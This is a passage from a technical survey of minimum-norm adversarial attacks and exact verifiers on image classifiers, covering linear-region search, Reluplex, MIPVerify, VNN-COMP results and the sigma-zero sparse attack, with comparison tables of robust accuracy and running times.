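| Seventh region search | 0.93 |

Each new search started from the previous one's result. The first region search produced most of the improvement, and the binary search added almost nothing. By the seventh search, the attack had overtaken Carlini-Wagner on 24 of the 79 images. The results were still improving slowly, so the limit on the number of regions had made them somewhat less accurate. These 79 images were the attack's worst cases on this network, and repeated searches would help less on a typical image.

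### The 2019 version

The original attack ran on CPUs with a commercial solver and was applied to networks with up to 10,240 hidden units. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extended it to convolutional and residual networks with up to 2.9 million units.

For the largest network, a table of the region's inequalities would have almost nine billion entries. The new solver, designed for graphics cards, never builds this table. It uses only products of the table with a vector, which it computes with forward and backward passes through the network. It runs 500 iterations of accelerated gradient descent per region to get an approximate solution. The attack then checks whether the model misclassifies the resulting point. If not, it moves the point outwards in small steps, as long as the perturbation stays smaller than the best so far. Croce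 and colleagues report that the new attack is more than 1,000 times faster than the old one.

**Abandoning hopeless regions.** The solver works on the dual problem, whose value is always a lower bound on the region's minimum. Once this bound exceeds the size of the best known perturbation, the region cannot improve the result and the solver can stop. Suppose that a search in the two-region example already has the perturbation of size 0.509 and now checks the region where the unit is off. If the objective is half the squared distance, the dual function is

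$$q(\mu) = 0.9\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu^2, \qquad \text{distance} \ge \sqrt{2\,q(\mu)}.$$

The solver raises $\mu$ from zero towards the optimum at 0.9. At $\mu = 0.2$ the lower bound is 0.566, so the solver can drop the region. The smaller the starting perturbation, the sooner the solver can drop such regions. The attack also stores the pattern of active units for each region it has checked, so it never solves the same region twice.

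**Biased sampling.** The new version keeps no pool and draws points only around the current best example, 80% of them on the side facing the original image. Each point's distance from the best example is the current perturbation size multiplied by $X^\gamma$, where $X$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 6 or 9. With $\gamma = 6$, half the distances are below 1.6% of the perturbation size. In tests on an ordinary MNIST network, the bias towards the original barely changed the final result. Values of $\gamma$ from 3 to 9 worked about equally well, but $\gamma = 1$, which makes the distance uniform as in the 2018 version, was much worse.

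The new starting points come from training images instead of DeepFool. The attack ranks the wrong labels by the model's score for the original image. For each of the top few, it finds the closest training image that the model puts in that class, then uses a binary search to move it to the decision boundary. The attack runs separately from each start, with five starts on MNIST, 15 on traffic signs and three on CIFAR-10, and checks 400 or 500 regions per start.

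The released code, *linear region attack*, tests 100 evenly spaced points on the line instead of using the binary search, and takes the misclassified point closest to the original. This is safer when the line crosses the boundary more than once, because a binary search may end at a more distant crossing.

### Was the DeepFool start worth having?

Croce and colleagues say they dropped DeepFool because they preferred not to depend on another attack. They do not compare the two kinds of starting points on the same images, so the change does not show that training images work better.

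DeepFool sometimes fails, which is a better argument against starting from it than its running time. In the 2018 tests, it found no adversarial example for 49 of 1,000 images on one MNIST network, and Croce and Hein had to search along the line to a black image instead. Even when DeepFool succeeds, its perturbation can be several times larger than necessary, as FAB's results on the adversarially trained MNIST network showed. Starting points in several classes also give the search more than one part of the boundary to explore, which matters more because the search now samples so close to its best example. Running time cannot have been the reason for replacing DeepFool, since it took less than a minute for 500 CIFAR-10 images and the whole region search took 150 hours.

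A better start could save very little on an easy network. When the search started from training images, its results on the ordinary traffic-sign network were almost final after about 15 regions. DeepFool's example would therefore be most useful as an extra start, since it takes almost no compute and can only lower the final perturbation size.

### Where established attacks overestimated robustness

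Croce and colleagues compared their attack with DeepFool, with PGD using up to 10,000 random restarts, and with Carlini-Wagner using up to 100,000 iterations per search step. The largest differences were on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which they had trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The table gives its estimated robust accuracy under $\ell_2$ for 500 images:

| $\ell_2$ size | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Region search |
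|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.8% | 88.8% | 87.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 93.2% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 91.8% | 64.4% | 53.6% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 90.4% | 53.8% | 24.8% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 84.8% | 46.8% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

At a perturbation size of 2.0, the best rival attack left 53.6% of images correctly classified, while the region search left 3.2%. Carlini-Wagner still left 64.4% after ten times as many iterations. An earlier study combined the best results of 11 attacks on this network and left 35% at a size of 1.5, where the region search alone left 25.8%.

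*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) explains why gradient attacks fail here. The strongest filters in the network's first layer respond only when a pixel exceeds 0.3 or 0.7. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so nearly all these filters start switched off, with a gradient of zero. An $\ell_2$ attack could switch some on by brightening a few pixels a lot, but the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels to choose. The unit in the two-region example has the same effect.

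This explanation suggests that the starting point matters. A training image of another digit already has bright pixels where the original is black, so some of the hidden filters are on. On a similar network that Tramèr and Boneh trained, PGD and Carlini-Wagner each left about 78% of images correctly classified under $\ell_2$. The Boundary Attack, which also starts from a misclassified image but uses no gradients, left 14%. The region search uses the network's derivatives to form the constraints of each problem, but it computes them in regions that a search from the original image may never reach.

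The gap was also wide on two MNIST networks trained to be provably robust under $\ell_\infty$. On one of them, at a perturbation size of 1.5, the region search gave an estimate of 25.0%, compared with 42.8% for the best competing attack. On traffic signs, the region search gave or tied for the lowest estimate on all three networks at every size, but its largest lead was 4.2 percentage points.

On three CIFAR-10 networks, Carlini-Wagner did slightly better on average than the region search. Its estimates averaged 0.37 percentage points above the best attack's, while the region search's averaged 0.60 points above. In the worst case, the region search was 1.4 points above the best attack and Carlini-Wagner was 1.8 points above. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples are easier to find on these networks, so even weaker attacks come close to the minimum. On the networks with 2.9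 million units, the region search and PGD with 1,000 restarts were within three points of each other at every size, though the sample was only 100 images.

### Cost and limits

For 500 images on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the running times on one graphics card were:

| Attack | Total time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | under 1 minute | under 0.12 seconds |
| PGD, 10,000 restarts | 18 hours for each perturbation size | about 2 minutes for each size |
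| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations per search step | 55 hours | 6.6 minutes |
| Region search | 150 hours | 18 minutes |

The region search is slow because each region requires its own optimisation. With three starts, 400 regions per start and 500 solver iterations per region, it would take 600,000 iterations per image, although the early stopping rule avoids some of them.

FAB soon made most of the linear-region search's computation unnecessary. Croce and Hein compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks under $\ell_2$. The average robust accuracy over five perturbation sizes was 36.4% for FAB with ten restarts, 37.0% for the region search, and about 45% for both PGD and Carlini-Wagner. On the adversarially trained MNIST network at size 2.0, robust accuracy was 1.8% under FAB with ten restarts and 3.2% under the region search. FAB took about 1.2 seconds per image on CIFAR-10.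 Croce and Hein left the region search out of their Restricted ImageNet tests because it hardly scales to networks of that size.

The method also requires a piecewise-linear network. The network can use ReLU and leaky ReLU units, convolutions, residual connections, batch normalisation, and average or max pooling. It cannot use smooth activation functions, because it would then have no regions in which it is exactly linear. Preprocessing can also break the requirement. The largest networks divided each image by its own standard deviation, and Croce and colleagues had to replace this with division by a constant before the attack could run. Their fast solver covers only $\ell_2$, so other norms would need different solvers.

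Researchers in mathematical optimisation have since developed the idea for a related problem, maximising a trained network's output. Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, solve a linear program in one region and then step slightly past the solution in the same direction to find a single next region to try. They tested this as a fixed-budget attack on 50 MNIST images, with an $\ell_1$ limit of 5 and an hour per image. It beat the commercial solver Gurobi by at least 1% on 68% of the images and lost by at least that much on 30%. In a sequel with the same main title, Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that even one linear program per region takes too much computation once networks are large enough. They replace the linear programs with gradient steps, which did better than the region-by-region methods on the larger of their randomly initialised test networks.

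## Exact solvers started from an attack's result

Linear-region attacks solve the minimum-norm problem in a sample of regions and keep the best result. An exact solver must account for every region that could hold a closer adversarial example, so the perturbation it returns is the true minimum. Exact solvers are feasible only for small networks, where they can be used to measure how far the perturbations from fast attacks exceed the minimum. An adversarial example from a fast attack can also make the solver faster.

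### Why the exact minimum is hard to find

A ReLU network can evaluate logical formulas. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then $1-a$ computes "not $a$", $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ computes "$a$ and $b$", and $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$ computes "$a$ or $b$". These operations can be combined into a network that changes its label only when the input makes a given formula true. Attacking that network means finding values that satisfy the formula. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but no known method finds one quickly for every formula.

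*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) uses a construction of this kind to prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance. The result holds under $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, for targeted and untargeted attacks. Computing the minimum distance is therefore NP-hard, since it would also answer that question.

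The proof concerns the hardest possible networks, and trained networks can be much easier. Both kinds appear in an annual competition for verifiers, programs that prove properties of neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of tasks that consists of 100 random formulas, each with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the organisers know in advance which ones do.

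### Reluplex

Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett, Dill and two colleagues published in 2017, checks whether any input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gets a different label from $x$. It returns such an input or proves that none exists.

Reluplex represents the network as linear equations plus one ReLU condition per hidden unit. It extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programs. The solver first looks for values that satisfy the linear part, ignoring the ReLU conditions, and then repairs the violated conditions one at a time. If the same unit's condition needs repeated repair, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. A network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off, but one contradiction often rules out many of them.

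The first version handled only $\ell_\infty$. Carlini and colleagues added $\ell_1$ with the identity $|v| = \mathrm{ReLU}(2v) - v$, which adds one ReLU condition per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST image. Reluplex is slow even without these conditions. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that it can take several hours to find one minimum for a network with five inputs and 300 hidden units.

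### MIPVerify

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, put the whole minimum-norm problem into this form. Their verifier, MIPVerify, first computes a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$ for the input $z$ of each ReLU unit. If both limits have the same sign, the unit is always on or always off, and its output $r$ is a linear function of $z$. Otherwise, MIPVerify adds a variable $a$ that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off:

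$$r \ge 0, \quad r \ge z, \quad r \le U a, \quad r \le z - L(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Setting $a = 0$ forces $r$ to be zero, and setting $a = 1$ forces $r$ to equal $z$.

A general-purpose solver then minimises the distance by branch and bound. It first lets every $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the true minimum. The solver then splits the problem into two cases, with one variable fixed at 0 or 1, computes a new bound for each, and repeats the process. Like the 2019 linear-region search, it drops any case whose bound exceeds the distance to the best adversarial example found so far.

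An example from a fast attack lets the solver drop cases from the beginning. It also narrows the limits $L$ and $U$, because the solver only has to consider inputs closer than that example. The two-region network from the previous section, with margin $0.9 - v - 4\max(0,\ u-0.3)$ and the original image at $(0,0)$, shows the effect. Both values must now stay between 0 and 1. Under $\ell_\infty$ the nearest boundary point is $(0.42, 0.42)$, while DeepFool stops near $(0, 0.9)$. The table gives the solver's first lower bound, before it has fixed any variable:

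| Size of the known example | Range of $u - 0.3$ | First lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| None known | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.237 |
| 0.9 (DeepFool) | −0.3 to 0.6 | 0.245 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.2 | 0.346 |
| 0.45 | −0.3 to 0.15 | 0.386 |

DeepFool's example hardly helps here, because its distance is more than twice the minimum. With an example at 0.45, the first bound is within 10% of the answer. Fixing $a = 0$ then requires a change of 0.9, which is more than 0.45, so the solver drops that case. Fixing $a = 1$ gives 0.42. In a larger network, narrower limits also let the solver prove that many units cannot switch, so it needs no variables for them.

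Tjeng and colleagues measured how much the limits matter on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU units, for perturbations of up to 0.1. The main search averaged 0.08 seconds per image with limits computed for that small neighbourhood, and 56 seconds with limits computed for all possible images. The user had set the neighbourhood's size in advance, but when the solver is looking for a minimum, an attack's result can supply it. *FormuEvo* (2026), which has a language model evolve better formulations of such programs, includes the minimum $\ell_1$ perturbation as a test problem, but its standard formulation computes the limits over the full range of pixel values instead of using an attack's result.

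MIPVerify found minimum $\ell_\infty$ perturbations on small MNIST networks 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Its running time depends less on the total number of units than on how many can switch. Two networks each had 4,804 units. In one, an average of 121 could switch, and MIPVerify took 3.5 seconds per image. In the other, which was adversarially trained, an average of 546 could switch, and it took 136 seconds per image.

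For some networks, Tjeng and colleagues resolved every image in the MNIST test set, which gives the exact robust accuracy. The next table compares it with PGD's estimate for four networks of the same design, each trained to withstand perturbations of the size given:

| $\ell_\infty$ size | PGD's estimate | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% |
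| 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% |

PGD's error grew from 0.3 to almost 10 percentage points. For most of the images it missed, the smallest adversarial perturbation was only slightly below the allowed size, so few perturbations within the limit would have worked.

### A binary search below a Carlini-Wagner example

Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to find minimum perturbations, starting each search from an example found by the Carlini-Wagner attack. The minimum must lie between zero and this example's distance. Each call to Reluplex checks whether there is an adversarial example within the distance at the midpoint of this range. If there is, the upper end comes down; otherwise, the lower end goes up. The search stops when the range is narrower than 0.001.

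Suppose that the attack has found an example at 0.042 and that the true minimum is 0.038. These are the averages for one of the settings that Carlini and colleagues tested. If Reluplex always returns an example exactly at the tested size, the search goes as follows:

| Call | Size tested | Adversarial example? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | no | 0.0210 to 0.0420 |
| 2 | 0.0315 | no | 0.0315 to 0.0420 |
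| 3 | 0.0368 | no | 0.0368 to 0.0420 |
| 4 | 0.0394 | yes | 0.0368 to 0.0394 |
| 5 | 0.0381 | yes | 0.0368 to 0.0381 |
| 6 | 0.0374 | no | 0.0374 to 0.0381 |

A search that starts from distance $D$ takes $\log_2(D/0.001)$ calls to Reluplex, rounded up. It takes 6 calls from 0.042 and 10 from 1, the largest possible change under $\ell_\infty$, so starting from the attack's result saves four calls out of ten. The saving in time may be smaller. The skipped calls would have tested distances of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, where adversarial examples exist and Reluplex needs to find only one. The search must still make the calls just below the minimum, and each of these requires a complete proof that no adversarial example exists. Carlini and colleagues did not time the search without the attack.

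Starting distances are much larger under $\ell_1$. They averaged 7.55 over all trials on the ordinary network, and a search from that distance takes 13 solver calls. The larger distances and the 784 extra ReLU conditions made the $\ell_1$ searches slower.

The experiments used a small MNIST network with 24 units per layer and fewer than 100 in total, once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues took ten images and tried to reach each of the nine wrong labels, which makes 90 trials per setting. The distances and gaps below are averages over the trials that Reluplex finished:

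| Network and norm | Finished | Carlini-Wagner | True minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, $\ell_1$ | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_1$ | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Reluplex timed out in 171 of the 360 trials. Carlini and colleagues disregard the 34.9% because it comes from only six trials. The other averages may be unrepresentative too, since the finished trials were not a random sample. On the ordinary network under $\ell_\infty$, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in the finished trials but 0.063 in all 90, so Reluplex mostly timed out where the adversarial examples were farther away. Carlini and colleagues could not explain why the adversarially trained network was easier to solve although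 its distances were larger.

The Carlini-Wagner attack estimated the ratio between the two networks' minimum distances more accurately than it estimated either distance. On the 35 $\ell_\infty$ trials that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the true minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distances found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. In 7 of the 35 trials, however, adversarial training brought the closest adversarial example nearer, by 12.8% on average.

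### A small step in the right direction

In many trials, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. Large gaps tended to occur on the same image. For example, on the adversarially trained network, an image of a nine had gaps of 21% to 47% across target labels. In the worst cases, Carlini and colleagues found that gradient descent had first moved away from the closest adversarial example and then settled in a worse local minimum.

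They tested this explanation by changing where the attack began. When they first moved the image a small step towards the true minimum, gradient descent converged to that minimum. Taking random steps first did not help much, as expected in 784 dimensions, where a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular one (the cosine of the angle is typically about 0.04).

This is unusually direct evidence that the start of a search can decide its result. The attack could reach the true minimum by refinement, and it failed only because it had started towards the wrong part of the boundary. The experiment is circular as a method, because choosing the step requires the answer. A different attack might supply a useful direction without the answer, but Carlini and colleagues did not try one.

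### Seven attacks against the true minimum

Those results come from only 90 trials per setting on one small network design. Marro and Lombardi compared fast attacks with exact minima on 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. They measured distance in $\ell_\infty$ and counted any wrong label as a success. For each dataset they trained nine networks, using three small designs and three training methods. The networks had one or two hidden layers and between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. They were not very accurate, especially on CIFAR-10, where they classified only 32% to 56% of images correctly.

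Marro and Lombardi compared MIPVerify with seven attacks: PGD, a closely related attack, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, Brendel-Bethge, the fast gradient sign method, and uniform noise. For each image, they kept the closest adversarial example that any of the seven found. Its distance from the original image exceeded the true minimum by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. The difference was below 1/255, the step between adjacent pixel values, for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images.

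No single attack came this close. The table shows how far each one's average distance was above the true minimum:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, with a search over sizes | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| Fast gradient sign, with a search over sizes | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| All seven together | 4.1% | 2.2% |

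The pool does better because the attacks fail on different images. Brendel-Bethge is the clearest example. Its very poor average on CIFAR-10 comes from a run that started at an image blended with noise and used a very low learning rate. A shorter run with a higher learning rate reduced the average gap to 51%, which is still poor. Yet when Marro and Lombardi removed this second version from a faster pool, the pool's average gap rose from 2.0% to 4.1%. Brendel-Bethge evidently found the closest example on many images and got stuck far away on others. In the faster pool, DeepFool and Brendel-Bethge together came within 2.5% of the minimum without the other attacks.

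Marro and Lombardi ran these two attacks separately and kept the better result. Starting Brendel-Bethge from DeepFool's example would have prevented Brendel-Bethge's worst failures, provided that the attack kept the closest example from its run. They did not test this.

They tested the attacks with a limit of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 model calls per image. DeepFool was not the strongest attack overall, but it gave adequate results in very few calls. They left out Carlini-Wagner and Brendel-Bethge because the number of calls those attacks made depended on how many images were attacked at once. DeepFool probably did better here than it would on deeper networks, since a linear approximation of the boundary is likely to be good when a network has only one or two hidden layers.

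### Predictable errors

Marro and Lombardi were interested in attacks as a safety check: a system could run an attack on every input and flag those that have an adversarial example nearby. The attack does not have to find the closest adversarial example, as long as its error is predictable. If it always overestimated the distance by 10%, the user could correct for that.

The pool's errors were very regular. A straight line fitted to the attacks' distances explained more than 99% of the variation in the true distances on average ($R^2$ of 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10). The worst of the 18 networks, a small, adversarially trained MNIST network, had an $R^2$ of 0.981 and an average gap of 8.8%.

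Marro and Lombardi also fitted lines that the true distance should fall below for only 1% of images, and checked them on held-out images. Across the two pools and 18 networks, the actual share was between 0.9% and 1.3% in 35 of 36 cases and 4.1% in the other. These lines turn an attack's upper bound into a statistical lower bound, though not a proven one. Fitting them requires exact solutions for the same network, which are unavailable for larger networks.

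### What the solver received from the attacks

Marro and Lombardi explain in an appendix that they used the attacks' results to give MIPVerify an upper limit on the distance, which makes the solver run faster. On MNIST, these results came from a pool of attacks with slightly different settings. Because of rounding errors, the solver could find no solution if the limit was slightly too small, so they multiplied it by 1.05 and, if MIPVerify still found nothing, by 1.25, 1.5 or 2. The first runs lasted up to two minutes. If they did not prove that the solution was optimal, a run of up to two hours followed.

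Starting the solver from an attack's result does not bias the comparison, because a limit above the true minimum cannot change an exact solver's answer. Leaving out unsolved cases might bias it, because these images are harder and the attacks' errors on them are unknown. The solver failed to prove the optimum for 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 examples, and on one CIFAR-10 network it succeeded for only 56%.

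The whole process, including the slower pool of attacks and test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, or about five years on a single core. The faster pool took about eight hours on a six-core desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card, and its average gaps were 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10. Exact solutions therefore took roughly a thousand times as many core-hours, not counting the graphics card. Nobody ran the solver without the attacks' limits, so it is unknown how much time the limits saved.

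Marro and Lombardi published all the adversarial examples found by the solver and the attacks as a dataset called UG100. Anyone who develops a new attack can run it on the same networks and measure how much larger its perturbations are than the true minimum, instead of only comparing it with other attacks.

### Cheaper bounds from below

Some verifiers avoid the search over on and off states by replacing each ReLU with a looser linear description. They are much faster than exact solvers but give only a lower bound on the minimum distance. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that a large family of these methods can achieve. The distances PGD found were still 1.5 to 5 times as large as those bounds.

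On small networks, most of the gap between the attack's distance and the certified lower bound seems to come from the verifiers. Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified lower bound under $\ell_\infty$ was less than half of the true minimum, while the distance found by Marro and Lombardi's pool of attacks was only a few percent above the true minimum. For networks too large for an exact solver, the attack's distance is therefore probably the better estimate of the minimum, although only the lower bound is guaranteed not to exceed it.

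### How verifiers use attacks in 2026

Current verifiers combine fast linear bounds with branch and bound and run much of the work on graphics cards. Several tools first look for a counterexample by PGD or random sampling and attempt a proof only if they find none. In the 2026 competition, an attack cannot shorten a search over perturbation sizes, because each task fixes the size or another range of inputs.

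A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple shows how far this goes. It runs PGD and then computes simple bounds, with no branching. Ladner and colleagues report these totals for the main part of the competition:

| Tool | Counterexamples found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (winner) | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. On two CIFAR-100 networks, each tool found 33 counterexamples, but the winner proved 127 properties and SuperSimple proved none. On networks trained to be provably robust, each found 11 counterexamples, and the winner proved 27 properties while SuperSimple again proved none. On these image classifiers, PGD found about as many counterexamples as the best verifier.

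Designers also take PGD into account when creating the tasks. For two small vision transformers, they removed every image on which PGD succeeded within 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, and every image a simple verifier could handle. Another set of tasks contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, to test whether a verifier wrongly "proves" that none exists.

Attacks can also speed up proofs. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) presents a verifier for properties that must hold across all inputs, not just around one image. Using adversarial attacks and dependencies in the problem made the verifier 78.6 times faster, but this figure combines the effects of both.

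### Network sizes within reach

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle, because the number of input values that may change matters at least as much. These are the winner's results on three sets of tasks from 2026:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values that can change | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
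| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The collision-avoidance networks have 300 hidden units. Some of the tasks on these networks originally took days, and the 2026 time limit was under two minutes. The largest network in the competition is an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks allow only one pixel to change.

These results are for fixed perturbation sizes, and finding the minimum for an image takes several such proofs. A good attack therefore matters more when each proof takes more computation. If an attack finds an adversarial example at 8/255, three solver calls are enough to locate the minimum to within 1/255, compared with eight when the search starts from the full pixel range. If any call times out, the remaining interval is wider.

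Timeouts are common even on networks trained to be easy to verify. For the competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, 1,433 of them on one CIFAR-10 network. The verifier proved 60.3% of that network's images robust at 2/255, so its true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%. As *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out, verifiers bound robust accuracy from below and attacks bound it from above. A stronger attack could lower the 74.6% by breaking some of the unresolved images, but only further proofs can raise the 60.3%.

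## Sparse perturbations: sigma-zero and the l0 and l1 norms

Exact solvers have mostly measured distance in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which a small perturbation can change every pixel slightly. A sparse perturbation changes few values, often by a lot. Scionis and colleagues note that the available benchmarks do not cover robustness to sparse perturbations, although a network that withstands small changes across the whole image can be much weaker against sparse ones.

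### Why a count defeats gradient descent

If a perturbation changes three values, making any of those changes slightly larger or smaller leaves its $\ell_0$ size at 3. The $\ell_0$ size jumps by 1 when an unchanged value is changed, and its gradient is zero wherever the gradient exists, so gradient descent cannot use it to determine which change to drop.

The problem is still easy on a linear model. If the two values in the example with the margin of 2 and gradient $(3, 4)$ start at 0.8 and 0.3, lowering the first can reduce the margin by up to $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$, and lowering the second can reduce it by up to $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$. Lowering the first by slightly more than 0.67 makes the margin negative, so the attack only has to change that value, even though the second has the steeper gradient. With more values, an attack can sort them by how much each can reduce the margin and change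 them in that order, largest first, until the margin is negative.

This method fails on neural networks because a sparse attack often moves a value across most of its range, far beyond the distance over which the gradient is accurate. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested attacks that change whole pixels and measured the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of changing one more pixel. It was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models. On five ImageNet networks it was between −0.21 and 0.04. Trying every combination is infeasible, since there are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose ten of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values.

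### Sigma-zero step by step

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth function. Their attack minimises

$$\max(m(x+\delta),\,0) + \mathbb{1}[\text{model is right}] + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001,$$

while keeping the pixels valid. The second term is 1 if the model classifies the image correctly and 0 otherwise. It makes every misclassified image score better than every correctly classified one, but the attack sets its gradient to zero, so it never affects a step.

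Each part of the sum is close to 1 for a large change and exactly 0 for no change. For the perturbation $(0.5, -0.1, 0.02, 0)$, whose true count is 3, the parts are:

| Change | Part of the smooth count | Slope (absolute) | Part if σ were 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.016 | 1.000 |
| −0.1 | 0.909 | 1.65 | 0.999 |
| 0.02 | 0.286 | 20.4 | 0.976 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.19 | | 2.97 |

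A smaller $\sigma$ gives a more accurate count. The function is useful because its slope is steep at the change of 0.02 and nearly flat at the change of 0.5, so minimizing it strongly reduces the small change and barely affects the large one. The squared $\ell_2$ norm does the reverse, because its slope grows with the size of the change.

The attack starts from the original image with a step size $\eta$ of 1 and a threshold $\tau$ of 0.3. Each iteration has five steps:

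1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest component, so that the largest becomes 1 or −1.
2. Move $\delta$ against this gradient by $\eta$ and clip the pixels to the valid range.
3. Undo every change smaller than $\tau$.
4. Reduce $\eta$ along a cosine curve, as FMN does.
5. Raise $\tau$ by $0.01\eta$ if the model now misclassifies the image, and lower it by the same amount if not.

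The attack returns the misclassified image with the fewest changes. It needs no penalty weight because the first term vanishes once the model misclassifies the image, leaving only the count to reduce. Dividing by the largest component cancels the factor $1/d$ at that stage, so the same step size works for small and large images.

In the example, suppose the model already misclassifies the input and $\eta$ has fallen to 0.02. The scaled gradient is about $(0.001, -0.08, 1, 0)$. The step removes the third change, shrinks the second from 0.1 to 0.098 and leaves the first almost as it was. With $\eta = 1$, the same step would send the third change far past zero, stopping only at the pixel limit, so the early iterations are rough. The threshold acts faster. At $\tau = 0.3$, it removes both small changes at once and leaves a single changed value. If the model still misclassifies the input, $\tau$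 rises and the attack tries to remove more.

Cinà and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see what each contributes. Their table appears to mislabel the two networks, since its figures match those for two CIFAR-10 networks trained against $\ell_1$ perturbations. On the first network, the full attack changed a median of 32 of 3,072 values. Without the threshold it changed 3,070, because the smooth count makes changes tiny but not exactly zero. Keeping $\tau$ fixed at 0.3 still gave 32, so adapting the threshold adds little when the gradient is scaled. It matters much more without scaling, where the attack changed 65 values with an adaptive threshold and 505 with a fixed one. Every version kept the smooth count, so the test does not show how much it contributes.

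### Fewer changes than FMN and Brendel-Bethge

The next table compares $\ell_0$ attacks after 1,000 iterations. Each cell gives the share of images that the model misclassifies with at most 24 changed values, the median number of changed values, seconds per image and the peak GPU memory in gigabytes. The shares include images that the model gets wrong without an attack. Batches held 32 images, or 16 for ImageNet.

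| Network | PDPGD | FMN | Brendel-Bethge, started from another image | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, TRADES | 17%; 42; 0.23; 0.04 | 51%; 24; 0.22; 0.04 | 29%; 89; 0.71; 0.07 | 98%; 9; 0.31; 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training | 27%; 63; 0.64; 1.32 | 49%; 26; 0.59; 1.31 | 66%; 16; 4.68; 1.64 | 77%; 11; 0.73; 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ adversarial training | 22%; 75; 0.41; 0.59 | 27%; 52; 0.24; 0.60 | 36%; 34; 5.28; 0.64 | 39%; 32; 0.43; 0.71 |
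| ImageNet, ordinary training | not run | 63%; 12; 0.73; 0.66 | 78%; 7; 232; 0.72 | 83%; 5; 1.18; 0.84 |
| ImageNet, robust transformer | not run | 40%; 58; 4.28; 2.97 | 47%; 31; 178; 3.07 | 51%; 23; 5.72; 3.20 |

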